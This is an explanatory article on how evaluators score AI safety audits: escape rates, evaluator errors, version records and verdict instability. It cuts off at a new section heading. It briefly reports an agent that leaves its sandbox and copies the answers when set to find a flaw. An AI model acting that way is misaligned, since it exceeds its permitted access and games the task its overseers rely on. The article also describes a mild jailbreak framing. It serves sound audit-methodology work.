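# Evaluator versions and evaluator disagreement in AI safety audits

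## What the evaluator decides in a safety audit

An AI safety audit tests whether an AI model stays within limits set by its developer or by law. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to a text prompt. The auditors may work for the developer, a government institute or an independent body. They send the model hundreds or thousands of prompts meant to push it over a limit, store its replies, and publish the percentage of attempts that worked. Reading every reply takes more time than most auditors have, so software usually decides which attempts worked. The software or person making these decisions is called the evaluator, and the published percentage is the share of attempts that the evaluator judged successful.

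Some audits test a model's safeguards against harmful answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that gets around those safeguards and draws out something the model would normally refuse. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a publisher instructs its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a reader asks for the ending outright, the chatbot refuses. If she asks for a bedtime story in which the gardener confesses to his niece, the chatbot writes the story and gives away the ending.

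Other audits test a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where a model can run commands and use tools without reaching the host machine. A model working this way is an agent. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which an agent escapes if it reads a small, harmless text file on the host machine. Agents may also leave a sandbox without being asked. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an agent that is told to find a software flaw but instead goes outside its environment and copies the answers. Jailbreaks and sandbox escapes are both escape results, findings that a model got past a boundary.

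### From one attempt to a percentage

In the detective novel example, the auditor starts with a plain request ("How does the book end?"), and an attack, here the bedtime-story framing, turns it into the prompt that the model receives. The prompt and the model's answer form a transcript, which also includes any tool calls if the model was working as an agent. The evaluator reads the transcript and returns a verdict, "escape" or "no escape", which the auditor records as 1 or 0. The escape rate, which most papers on jailbreaks call the attack success rate, is the number of escapes divided by the number of attempts.

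MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, did this with eight openly downloadable models. Maple and colleagues sent the models 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and versions of the same requests that attacks had rewritten. The evaluator marked 11.08% of answers to the plain requests and 18.65% of answers to the rewritten ones as violations.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the calculation in a way that keeps the evaluator in view:

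Escape rate(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is the i-th prompt, M(xᵢ) is the model's output for that prompt, and E is the evaluator, a function that returns 1 or 0. If the auditor swaps E for another evaluator and leaves the stored outputs alone, the percentage can move although the model has done nothing new. Erez and colleagues illustrate this with a single transcript. A keyword rule counted it as a successful attack, while a language model reading the same words recognised a refusal. (Across their whole test, evaluators of these two kinds were at odds in most categories of attack.)

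An escape rate therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the model and the prompts. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, the attacks raised the violation rate by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models got safer, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed between the two versions.

### Four kinds of evaluator

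The cheapest evaluator is a text-matching rule, which costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text. Typically it holds a list of refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry" or "is illegal", and marks as an escape every answer that contains none of them. Its usual mistake is a false alarm, in which it marks an answer as an escape because the model declined in words missing from the list or wandered off topic. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested some twenty evaluators on answers that people had already labelled. On one of its two datasets, a phrase list from 2023 caught 94% of the escapes, but only 53% of its "escape" verdicts were right. The rule can also miss an escape. A phrase list would count "I am sorry, I shouldn't spoil this, but it was the gardener" as a refusal because it contains an apology, even though it reveals the whole secret.

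A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into a few classes. It takes little compute to run, but labelling the examples takes a lot of human work. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected more than 7,000 human judgements to train and compare evaluators. Small models trained on such judgements agreed with people more than 80% of the time and needed about ten seconds on one graphics processor for an evaluation pass. A classifier's errors depend on the examples it was trained on. Commercial moderation services screen for overtly harmful language, so they can miss harmful answers that are politely worded. In the tests by Ran and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service caught 9% of the escapes in one dataset and 3% in the other. A classifier trained specifically on harmful answers caught 87% in the first dataset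 but only 58% in the second.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the transcript and written instructions and returns a verdict. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It can handle wording that no phrase list covers. In *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous requests from six scientific fields, a prompted GPT-5 matched human labels with about 85% accuracy, better than the phrase list and the moderation tools. It costs more than a rule, but not prohibitively so. Erez and colleagues paid an extra $5.25 for it on a scan that otherwise cost between $14 and $15.

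Prompted models can err in either direction. The MLCommons evaluator, an ensemble of prompted models, marked 37.9% of acceptable answers as violations and missed 16.4% of real violations. MLCommons had tuned it to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini differed from human labels on 14 of 200 answers, and 13 of those were harmful answers that it had marked as safe. When an audit uses a prompted model, someone therefore has to check whether the reported escape rate is too high or too low. The verdicts also depend on how the auditor words the instructions and, for a commercial model, on the provider's updates.

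People are the slowest and most expensive evaluators, and auditors check the other three kinds against human labels. One team that Ran and colleagues cite paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. *FLASK* (2023), which studied the general quality of answers rather than their safety, reported that a human rating cost $1.30 and took more than four minutes, while a GPT-4 rating cost 6 cents and took about two seconds. People typically err by applying the same standard in different ways. When nine MLCommons reviewers labelled the same 40 answers, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component questions behind it. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 answers in the reference set, so it is unknown how much a second reviewer would have disagreed on those.

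Matching refusal phrases was an early method, but researchers found that an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still give no useful help, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Some turned to toxicity and moderation classifiers, which measure offensiveness more than compliance. Others trained classifiers for the purpose, such as the one for the 2024 benchmark HarmBench, or prompted a capable language model. They first asked the model for a single overall verdict and later gave it a scoring rubric or a list of sub-questions. Ran and colleagues reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that prompted commercial models were already the most common choice, ahead of text matching (23.1%) and human evaluators. Rule-based evaluators are still in use, however, and made up 82% of the built-in evaluators in the version of Garak, a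 popular open-source program for scanning models for weaknesses, that Erez and colleagues tested in 2026.

### The success criterion and its stand-in

An evaluator can be right or wrong only once someone has defined what counts as an escape. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this success criterion, *s*, from the evaluator, *J*. The criterion is the ideal answer, roughly what an expert would decide after comparing the model's output with the stated policy. The evaluator is whatever the audit actually runs. Auditors want to draw conclusions about *s*, but the verdicts they collect come from *J*.

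A keyword rule may apply a sensible criterion inaccurately. The criterion itself may also be poor, and a more accurate evaluator would not fix that. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an audit that defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A one-line script could apply that definition without error, but the resulting escape rate would have nothing to do with safety.

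Real audits differ over the criterion in less obvious ways. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published escape rates, and one reason they give is that studies define success in at least three ways. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and some require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. Auditors using different definitions can therefore disagree even if their evaluators make no mistakes. Suppose the publisher's chatbot responds to the bedtime-story prompt with "Of course! The gardener put down his watering can and told her everything", and stops there. An auditor with the loosest definition records an escape because the chatbot has not refused. An auditor who requires a substantive attempt could decide either way. An auditor with the strictest definition records no escape because the ending is still secret.

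A written standard leaves the evaluator much less to decide. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. They count an answer that begins with "Sure" but provides nothing further as a refusal. MLCommons splits its standard into two documents. Under the first, annotators give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. The second contains the rules for turning those scores into a verdict. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. Because the evaluator is separate from both documents, MLCommons can replace it and check the replacement against the same standard.

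### Counting the errors

Once the criterion is fixed, people can label a sample of transcripts, and the auditor can compare the evaluator's verdicts with these reference labels. The labels are also a stand-in for *s*, but usually the best one available. Mu made this comparison for six published evaluators. The table shows the results for one of them, JailbreakBench's prompted evaluator, on 330 answers to jailbreak prompts, none of which was an outright refusal. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Mu reports. They come from running JailbreakBench's instructions on a substitute language model, which may perform differently from the original.

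| | People: escape | People: no escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator: escape** | 55 | 30 |
| **Evaluator: no escape** | 18 | 227 |

The evaluator caught 55 of the 73 true escapes, a sensitivity of 75%. It wrongly labeled 30 of the 257 non-escapes as escapes, a false positive rate of 12%. Of its 85 "escape" verdicts, 55 were correct, a precision of 65%. Its accuracy of 85% is misleadingly high because most of the 330 answers were not escapes. A program that always returned "no escape" would have been right 78% of the time.

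The escape rate on this sample is 26% by the evaluator's verdicts and 22% by people's. The gap is small because the evaluator's 30 false alarms and 18 misses partly cancel in the total. Those 48 wrong verdicts still matter to anyone who wants to know which attacks worked.

The evaluator's errors would not cancel in the same way for another model. Suppose the same evaluator, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, scores 1,000 attempts on a well-defended model, of which only 20 are true escapes. It catches about 15 of them and raises about 114 false alarms. The auditor reports an escape rate of 13% when the true rate is 2%, and only about 12% of the flagged transcripts are real escapes. Precision falls as escapes get rarer, even if the evaluator's error rates don't change.

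Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

Expected escape rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

An evaluator's errors can make models with the same escape rate appear to differ. In one example, two models each have a true escape rate of 50%, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. But it makes a different mix of errors on each, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%.

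In a labelled sample, the MLCommons evaluator caught 83.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. With those error rates, it should on average report a violation rate of at least 37.9%, whatever the model does. The benchmark's overall rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the error rates from the sample cannot have held for the main run. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests, under ten attacks and with a partly different set of models. The most likely explanation is that the main run contained many more plain refusals, which are easy to score. If so, the evaluator did better there than its published error rates suggest, but measuring how much better would require labels from the main run.

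## Recording which evaluator produced the result

An audit report that names its evaluator only as "GPT-4o" leaves out most of what produced the verdicts. The same model can judge the same transcripts differently if the auditor rewords its instructions, shortens the transcripts or changes the script that reads its answers. The evaluator version is the full set of settings that determines the verdicts. Changing any of them creates, strictly speaking, a new evaluator, and error rates measured on the old one may no longer apply.

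*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes several reasons a score can move after a change of evaluator. The new evaluator may be more capable, biased in another direction, or weak on a different part of the test set. The surrounding software may also have read its answers differently. Nobody can tell which from the score alone.

For a text-matching rule, the auditor records only the phrase list and the code that applies it, including details such as whether it ignores capitalization. A prompted language model has many more settings to record.

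### Which model gave the answers

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, largely determine how it reads a transcript. An auditor who runs a trained classifier or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can identify the weights exactly with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The model's name isn't enough, because compressed copies circulate under nearly the same name. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a compressed copy of Qwen3-14B that did about as well as the original on mathematics but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. The loss did not recur with a second model family, so it is hard to predict what a compressed copy will change.

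A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the auditor can identify it only by name. Sometimes the name is an alias, a label that the provider moves from one snapshot (a fixed, released set of weights) to the next. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview* as of September 2025. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to the alias `chat-latest` between 24 June and 24 November 2026. An auditor who used `chat-latest` at the start and end of that period would have recorded the same name for different models.

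An auditor can't tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. But `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with that generation. The auditor should look the name up in the provider's documentation, use the most specific ID available and note when she checked.

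The behaviour of even a fixed snapshot can change. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally cause minor differences. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An auditor who used GPT-6 Luna to judge an agent's screenshots on 24 September might have got different verdicts two days later under the same model name. The record therefore needs the time of every call. It should also include the provider's request IDs, which the provider can use to look up particular calls.

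### What the evaluator reads

Small changes to an evaluator's instructions can greatly change its results. Auditors may include worked examples in the instructions, and Verma found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of five examples. Verma tried five orders on one model, so the typical effect may be smaller. Evaluators that compare two answers can also be affected by which one comes first. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger evaluators that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers.

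The record should include the evaluator's complete instructions, word for word, with any examples in their original order. A link or an ID is a poor substitute because it can stop working. OpenAI used to let developers store prompts on its platform and call them by ID, but it set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for that feature. An auditor who had recorded only the ID could no longer use it to look up the instructions after that date.

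The success criterion needs its own entry and version number because an auditor may improve the wording of the instructions without changing the criterion, or tighten the criterion and forget to update the instructions. If the publisher decides in March that strong hints also meet the criterion, readers can see from the version number that the February and April escape rates are not comparable.

An evaluator's verdict also depends on how much of each transcript it receives. Suppose the chatbot writes a 3,000-word bedtime story and names the gardener in the last sentence. An evaluator that receives only the first 2,000 words will return "no escape", which is correct for those words. An agent's decisive act may be a command in the middle of the run, so an evaluator that receives only the closing message depends on the agent's own account. The auditor should record whether the evaluator received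 the system instructions, the prompt, the tool calls with their outputs, and any reasoning text. She should also record the length at which the software cuts a transcript and how many transcripts it cut.

### How the evaluator writes its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the decoding settings control how it picks each one. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and a seed fixes the random numbers. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt may produce different text. Verma changed only the attention backend, a low-level part of the software that runs a model, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

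Some hosted models no longer offer these controls. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a custom temperature, and OpenAI does not report the model's token probabilities, which an auditor could use to estimate how close a verdict was. For such a model, the auditor writes "not adjustable" and records the remaining settings, such as reasoning effort.

The cap on answer length is easy to overlook and can greatly change the result. Verma gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the answers were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024, almost every answer finished and accuracy was 93.18%. In a separate run at the 256-token cap with the model's reasoning switched on, the reasoning used all the tokens before any answer appeared. An evaluator that reasons before giving its verdict can also run out of tokens, so the record should include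 both the cap and the share of answers that reached it.

### From the answer to the verdict

A small program called a parser extracts the verdict from the text of the evaluator's answer. Verma stored one set of answers to the mathematics problems and scored it with three parsers. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser parser that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step. The same kind of mistake can happen in a safety audit. If an evaluator writes "This is not a refusal, so the attempt counts as an escape", a parser that searches for the word "refusal" records the wrong verdict. The auditor should keep the parser's code, or at least its exact rule and version.

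Some of the evaluator's answers contain no verdict that the parser can find. The evaluator may have reached its length cap, ignored the required format or declined to discuss harmful text. The auditor needs a rule for these cases. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers are unreadable and 141 of the other 940 contain the verdict "escape". If the software drops the unreadable answers, the escape rate is 15.0%. If it counts them as "no escape", the rate is 14.1%, and if it counts them as "escape", the rate is 20.1%. The record should give the rule and the number of answers it affected.

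An evaluator that returns a score also needs a threshold. If a classifier gives the bedtime story 0.62, the story counts as an escape at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. If an auditor stores the scores as well as the verdicts, others can apply a different threshold without rerunning the evaluator.

The aggregation rule turns several verdicts into one. If two of three evaluators call a transcript an escape, it counts as one under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule. The rule also affects results when an auditor repeats attempts. If she makes three attempts on each prompt, each with an independent 10% chance of success, she will count about 27% of prompts as broken if one success is enough, but only 3% if she requires two. She should record how many verdicts went into each result, where they came from and how she handled ties.

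### A debate that nobody could interpret

Yang and colleagues ran into problems in their own work because of a missing record. They had pairs of language models debate which of two answers, A or B, better followed an instruction, using a test set of 419 such choices. The models gave first verdicts and then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. When the weak Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. With two other strong partners, it rose by 30.5 and 28.9 points. Pairs from the same family, or of two strong models, gained between 0.5 and 5.0 points.

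In the first round, the software recorded every unreadable answer as "A", and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. It stored each round's verdicts without the raw answers or any note of whether the parser had worked, so an "A" the model gave can't be distinguished from a parsing failure. The data therefore don't establish that the weak model learned from the strong one's arguments.

Suppose, for example, that a model is right 80% of the time when its answer is readable, but half of its first-round answers are unreadable and are recorded as A by default. If A is correct half the time, the recorded first-round accuracy will be 65%. If all the answers in the next round are readable, recorded accuracy will rise to 80%, even though no argument has changed the model's answers.

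This effect may explain much or little of the real gains. Yang and colleagues would have to rerun the experiment to find out, and they present the result only as suggestive. If they had stored the raw answers and recorded whether each one parsed, they could have checked whether the gain held among the answers that were readable from the start.

### Software versions and human reviewers

An update to the evaluation software can change verdicts even when the auditor changes no settings. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in a release note for Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, that long responses from Google's Gemini models no longer stop at the per-request output cap. After an update like that, an evaluator whose answers used to break off before the verdict could start giving readable verdicts.

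Open-weight models also depend on an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates the text. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the engine changed the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points. That figure concerns the model under attack, but an open-weight evaluator runs on the same kind of software. The study also found that, among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine. The auditor should record the versions of the framework, the engine and the packages they rely on.

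For human evaluators, the guidelines serve as the instructions. If the auditor adds a paragraph about hints halfway through the labelling, the labels before and after it follow different standards, so the auditor should record which version of the guidelines the reviewer used for each label. The record should also include what the reviewers saw, in particular whether they saw the software's verdict before giving their own, and how they settled disagreements. When a person overrules a software verdict, the auditor should keep both verdicts. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a function in Inspect that preserves the original score and records who changed it and why.

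### When the provider withdraws the model

Providers shut down hosted models that audits use as evaluators. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, which SoSBench used as an evaluator, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o mini, which *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its table shows only three months for GPT-4o mini. Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

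After the shutdown, nobody can run the old evaluator on a new transcript unless the provider sells continued access, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases. An auditor who kept the transcripts can still rescore them with another evaluator without rerunning the tested model. If she kept the evaluator's raw answers, she can check for parsing mistakes and try other thresholds or aggregation rules. These files may contain harmful text, so she may have to restrict access to them, but deleting them would make a recheck impossible.

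An open-weight backup gives further protection if the auditor runs it on the same transcripts while the hosted evaluator is still available. She then knows how the two differ, and she keeps the backup's weights on her disk. The backup won't reproduce the original's verdicts exactly, but it gives later audits a fixed point of comparison.

### Manifests and logs

Software should record this information automatically. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present a tool that records much of it. The tool uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems such as infusion pumps. It doesn't judge jailbreaks, but its users also need to know which model and instructions produced a result. Every run writes a manifest, a file that lists the tool's version, the exact version of its code, the model, temperature and seed, and the full command that started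 the run. The manifest also contains a hash of the system description and another of the "constitution", the list of principles in the model's instructions. If someone edits the constitution between runs, its hash changes.

A separate log has one line for each model call, with the time, settings, length of the exchange, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response. When a DeepSeek model returned eight truncated answers, the tool marked those entries "not applicable" and recorded that it had done so. Yang and colleagues had no such record of their defaults.

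By default the tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses, to limit how much sensitive text it keeps. A hash can confirm that a saved text is the original, but the text can't be recovered from it, so an auditor who wants to rescore or reparse anything has to switch on full-text storage. The manifest is also only as precise as the model name the user enters. The paper's example command includes `openai/gpt-4o`, while OpenAI's retirement table lists two dated snapshots of GPT-4o. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that the same seed and temperature may not give identical output across providers, so they rely on the logs to show what the tool sent and received.

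Inspect records more of the evaluator's settings automatically. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a log includes the task version, the model and its generation settings, the evaluators (called "scorers") and their arguments, and the package versions. It identifies the code by its commit, a saved version in the project's history, and flags any uncommitted edits. The log also records how many transcripts each evaluator scored and how many it did not, the rule for combining repeated attempts, and any changes to the settings during the run. Inspect also notes when the model that answered was not the one the auditor requested, for both evaluators and the tested model.

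By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. To keep them all, the auditor has to add the option `--log-model-api`. She also has to supply the version of the success criterion, since software can't infer it. Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts and having the software reject a run if the evaluator's version is missing or the model entry is a movable label such as `main`.

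### A filled-in record

The following record belongs to an invented audit of the publisher's chatbot.

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Audit** | 12 May 2026; 200 prompts asking for the novel's ending, three attempts each, 600 transcripts |
| **Evaluator model** | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, a dated snapshot; time and request ID saved for every call |
| **Success criterion** | Version 2.0: the answer identifies the culprit; hints do not count |
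| **Instructions** | Version 4, full text on file with two worked examples in fixed order; SHA-256 hash begins `9b1e47` |
| **Transcript view** | System instructions, prompt and answer; limit of 8,000 tokens, which no transcript exceeded |
| **Decoding** | Temperature 0, no seed; cap of 1,024 tokens, which no answer reached |
| **Parser** | `parse_score.py`, version 3: takes the digit after "SCORE:" on the last line |
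| **Unreadable answers** | One retry, then a human verdict; 12 unreadable at first, 3 after the retry |
| **Threshold** | 0 = keeps the secret, 1 = hints, 2 = identifies the culprit; only 2 is an escape |
| **Aggregation** | One verdict per transcript; every attempt counts separately |
| **Software** | Inspect 0.3.206; audit code at commit `8e41b7c`, no unsaved edits; package list on file |
| **Human reviewer** | One person, guidelines version 1.2; saw the whole transcript but not the evaluator's answers |
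| **Stored material** | 600 transcripts and 612 raw evaluator answers, including retries |
| **Backup evaluator** | Qwen3-32B, weight hash begins `51d0ac`; scored the same transcripts on 13 May 2026 |
| **Result** | Evaluator: 83 transcripts scored 2, 41 scored 1 and 473 scored 0. Reviewer: 1 escape among the remaining 3. Escape rate: 84 of 600, or 14.0% |

If hints were counted, the last row shows that the escape rate would be between 20.8% and 21.2%, depending on whether the two transcripts that the reviewer cleared contain hints. The row also shows that the three unreadable answers made little difference, since the original rate would have stayed between 13.8% and 14.3% whatever the reviewer had decided about them.

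## Testing whether verdicts survive a rerun or an upgrade

The publisher's audit found an escape rate of 14.0%, or 84 escapes in 600 transcripts. If the auditor ran the same evaluator version over the same transcripts the next day, she might count 82 or 87. The count might change by far more if the provider withdrew the evaluator model and she had to use its successor. Because she kept the transcripts, she can test for both kinds of change without running the chatbot again.

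### Reading the same transcript twice

The flip rate is how often an unchanged evaluator gives a different verdict when it reads the same transcript again. With two passes, the auditor divides the number of transcripts whose verdict changed by the number the evaluator read twice. If 6 of 600 verdicts change, the flip rate is 1%.

Suppose the evaluator returns "escape" on a given transcript with probability p. Two independent readings then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if the evaluator always returns the same verdict, 18% if p is 0.1, and 50%, the maximum, if p is 0.5. An overall flip rate of 1% could therefore mean that each of the 600 transcripts has about a 1% chance of flipping, or that 12 of them have p = 0.5 and the rest always get the same verdict. The second case is easier to handle because a person can read 12 transcripts.

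The test has to use stored transcripts. If the auditor also reruns the tested model, its answers will change, and she can't tell which changes in the verdicts came from the evaluator. The model's own variation can be large: in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested 876 prompts on four models, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. *Exact on Paper* (2026) separates the model's variation from the evaluator's because it graded answers with fixed rules. Restarting the server that ran the tested model changed 1.38% of the graded outcomes, while regrading stored outputs changed none of 10,140.

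### The aisev study

Japan's AI Safety Institute released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment (aisev), a free tool for auditors, as open-source software in September 2025 (AISI Japan, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether aisev's evaluator returns the same verdict on the same item each time.

The aisev code calls the evaluator without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applies. Identical runs gave different verdicts on items near the line between pass and fail. On the worst items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, which made a single verdict about as informative as a coin toss.

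Tamba then set the temperature to 0, which reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Even under forced greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still received different verdicts. The test used 690 calls to models from two providers, across three tiers and five sampling configurations.

The seven items were borderline, so "1 or 2 in 7" does not estimate the share of unstable verdicts in an ordinary audit. Most transcripts in an audit are clear refusals or escapes, and their verdicts are probably much steadier. The study does show that a published safety tool left an important setting to the provider's default, and that the obvious fix was incomplete. A user who ran the tool once would not have noticed either problem.

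### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A model picks each token by its score. The computer calculates these scores by adding long lists of rounded numbers, and the rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the other requests the server is processing in the same batch. Verma sent one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. The output from the batch of 8 differed from the output of the prompt sent alone, starting at the 58th token. The outputs from the other batches matched the output of the prompt sent alone. This shows that batching can change a model's output, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

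A tiny numerical difference changes a verdict only if the evaluator was close to undecided. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) finds that safety evaluators change their votes at temperature 0, and points out that a changed vote may mean the two answers looked about equally safe. Transcripts whose verdicts flip are therefore good candidates for human review.

An auditor who runs an open-weight evaluator can remove this source of variation. *Exact on Paper* used a batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular inference engine, and the model produced identical text after every restart. But a verdict can repeat exactly and still be a close call. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They had three evaluators pick the best of five answers 100 times, changing only the seed. Agreement among the three ranged from 17% to 100% across the repetitions,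 although half of the values lay between 40% and 47%. Someone who fixed the seed would have seen only one of these values, however many times they reran the test.

Other hosted models besides GPT-6 Astra also lack a temperature control. In the catalogue of 205 models behind *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some of the 33 accept the setting and ignore it, so an audit record could truthfully list "temperature 0" for a request that the setting did not affect.

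*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI models graded the coursework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which allows temperature 0, gave 65% of the students the same total in all five runs. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 13%. The two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

### How large flip rates are

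Published flip rates vary too much for an auditor to reuse one. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at temperature 0 repeated 1,276 of 1,280 earlier verdicts on computer programs, a flip rate of 0.3%. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which repeats each item ten times, reports that 2% to 9% of verdicts from frontier evaluators differed from the original. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where evaluators chose the better of two answers, the mean flip rate was 13.6%, and 28% of the questions had a rate above 20%. Part of the spread probably comes from the task, since choosing between two decent answers involves more close calls than deciding whether a chatbot refused.

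A low flip rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 evaluators on two datasets of paired answers and measured how often a single run matched the majority verdict of all runs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest match rate on one dataset, at 99.5%. On the same dataset, it reversed 19% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, which should not affect the verdict. That was the highest reversal rate of the 14 evaluators.

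### Small effect on the rate, large effect on a gate

Suppose that 78 of the publisher's 600 transcripts are clear escapes and 510 are clear non-escapes. The evaluator calls each of the other 12 an escape half the time. The average count is 84, and the standard deviation is √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.7. In 96% of reruns, the auditor will count between 81 and 87 escapes, a rate of 13.5% to 14.5%, which is steady enough for most purposes.

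Now suppose the publisher will release the chatbot only if the escape rate is below 14%. That means 83 escapes or fewer, which happens in about 39% of reruns. The release then depends on when the auditor ran the script, even though the transcripts and the evaluator are the same. With a limit of 15%, the problem almost disappears, because the chatbot would fail only if all 12 unstable transcripts were judged escapes, which happens once in 4,096 runs.

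Some gates allow no escapes at all, usually because the harm would be severe. Suppose that 597 transcripts are clear non-escapes and that the evaluator calls each of the other three an escape 30% of the time. The measured escape rate never exceeds 0.5%, yet the model passes only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the team may run the evaluator up to three times and keep the first pass, the model passes 72% of the time. The auditor should fix the number of runs, and the rule for combining them, before seeing any verdicts.

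Real reruns often show the same pattern of many flips and a small net change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that regenerating the tested models' answers changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge refusals in answers to jailbreak prompts. When they repeated the judging, its counts were within one percentage point of the first run's.

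Changes in verdicts don't always cancel out, though. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a Tamil language model, the evaluator Kimi K3 read the same file of 100 replies four times at temperature 0 and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Across just the last three passes, the verdict changed on 18 of the 100 replies. "Usable" was a demanding standard with several parts, which leaves room for close calls, and the evaluator saw replies from up to twelve models at once in shuffled order. Still, a developer who had stopped after the first pass would have reported 57% with no sign that the score varied between passes.

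### How many passes to run

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends that every evaluation report both the "noise floor" (the share of rulings that the same evaluator changes on a second pass) and the number of graded items on which each main conclusion rests. For the gate that allows no escapes, that number is three, so readers can see that people should check those items.

An auditor can estimate the flip rate from a second pass over all transcripts or a random sample of them. If the auditor rereads 300 transcripts and no verdict changes, the true flip rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no changes only about 5% of the time.

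Finding the individual unstable transcripts takes more passes. If an evaluator is evenly split on a transcript, two passes will agree half the time, but five will all agree only 6% of the time. If it returns "escape" 10% of the time, five passes will all agree in 59% of cases, and 20 passes in 12%. It makes sense to run the extra passes where a wrong verdict would matter most, such as on every flagged transcript when the gate allows few or no escapes. If the evaluator scores transcripts before applying a threshold, the auditor can also pick out those with scores near the threshold.

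### What happens when the evaluator is replaced

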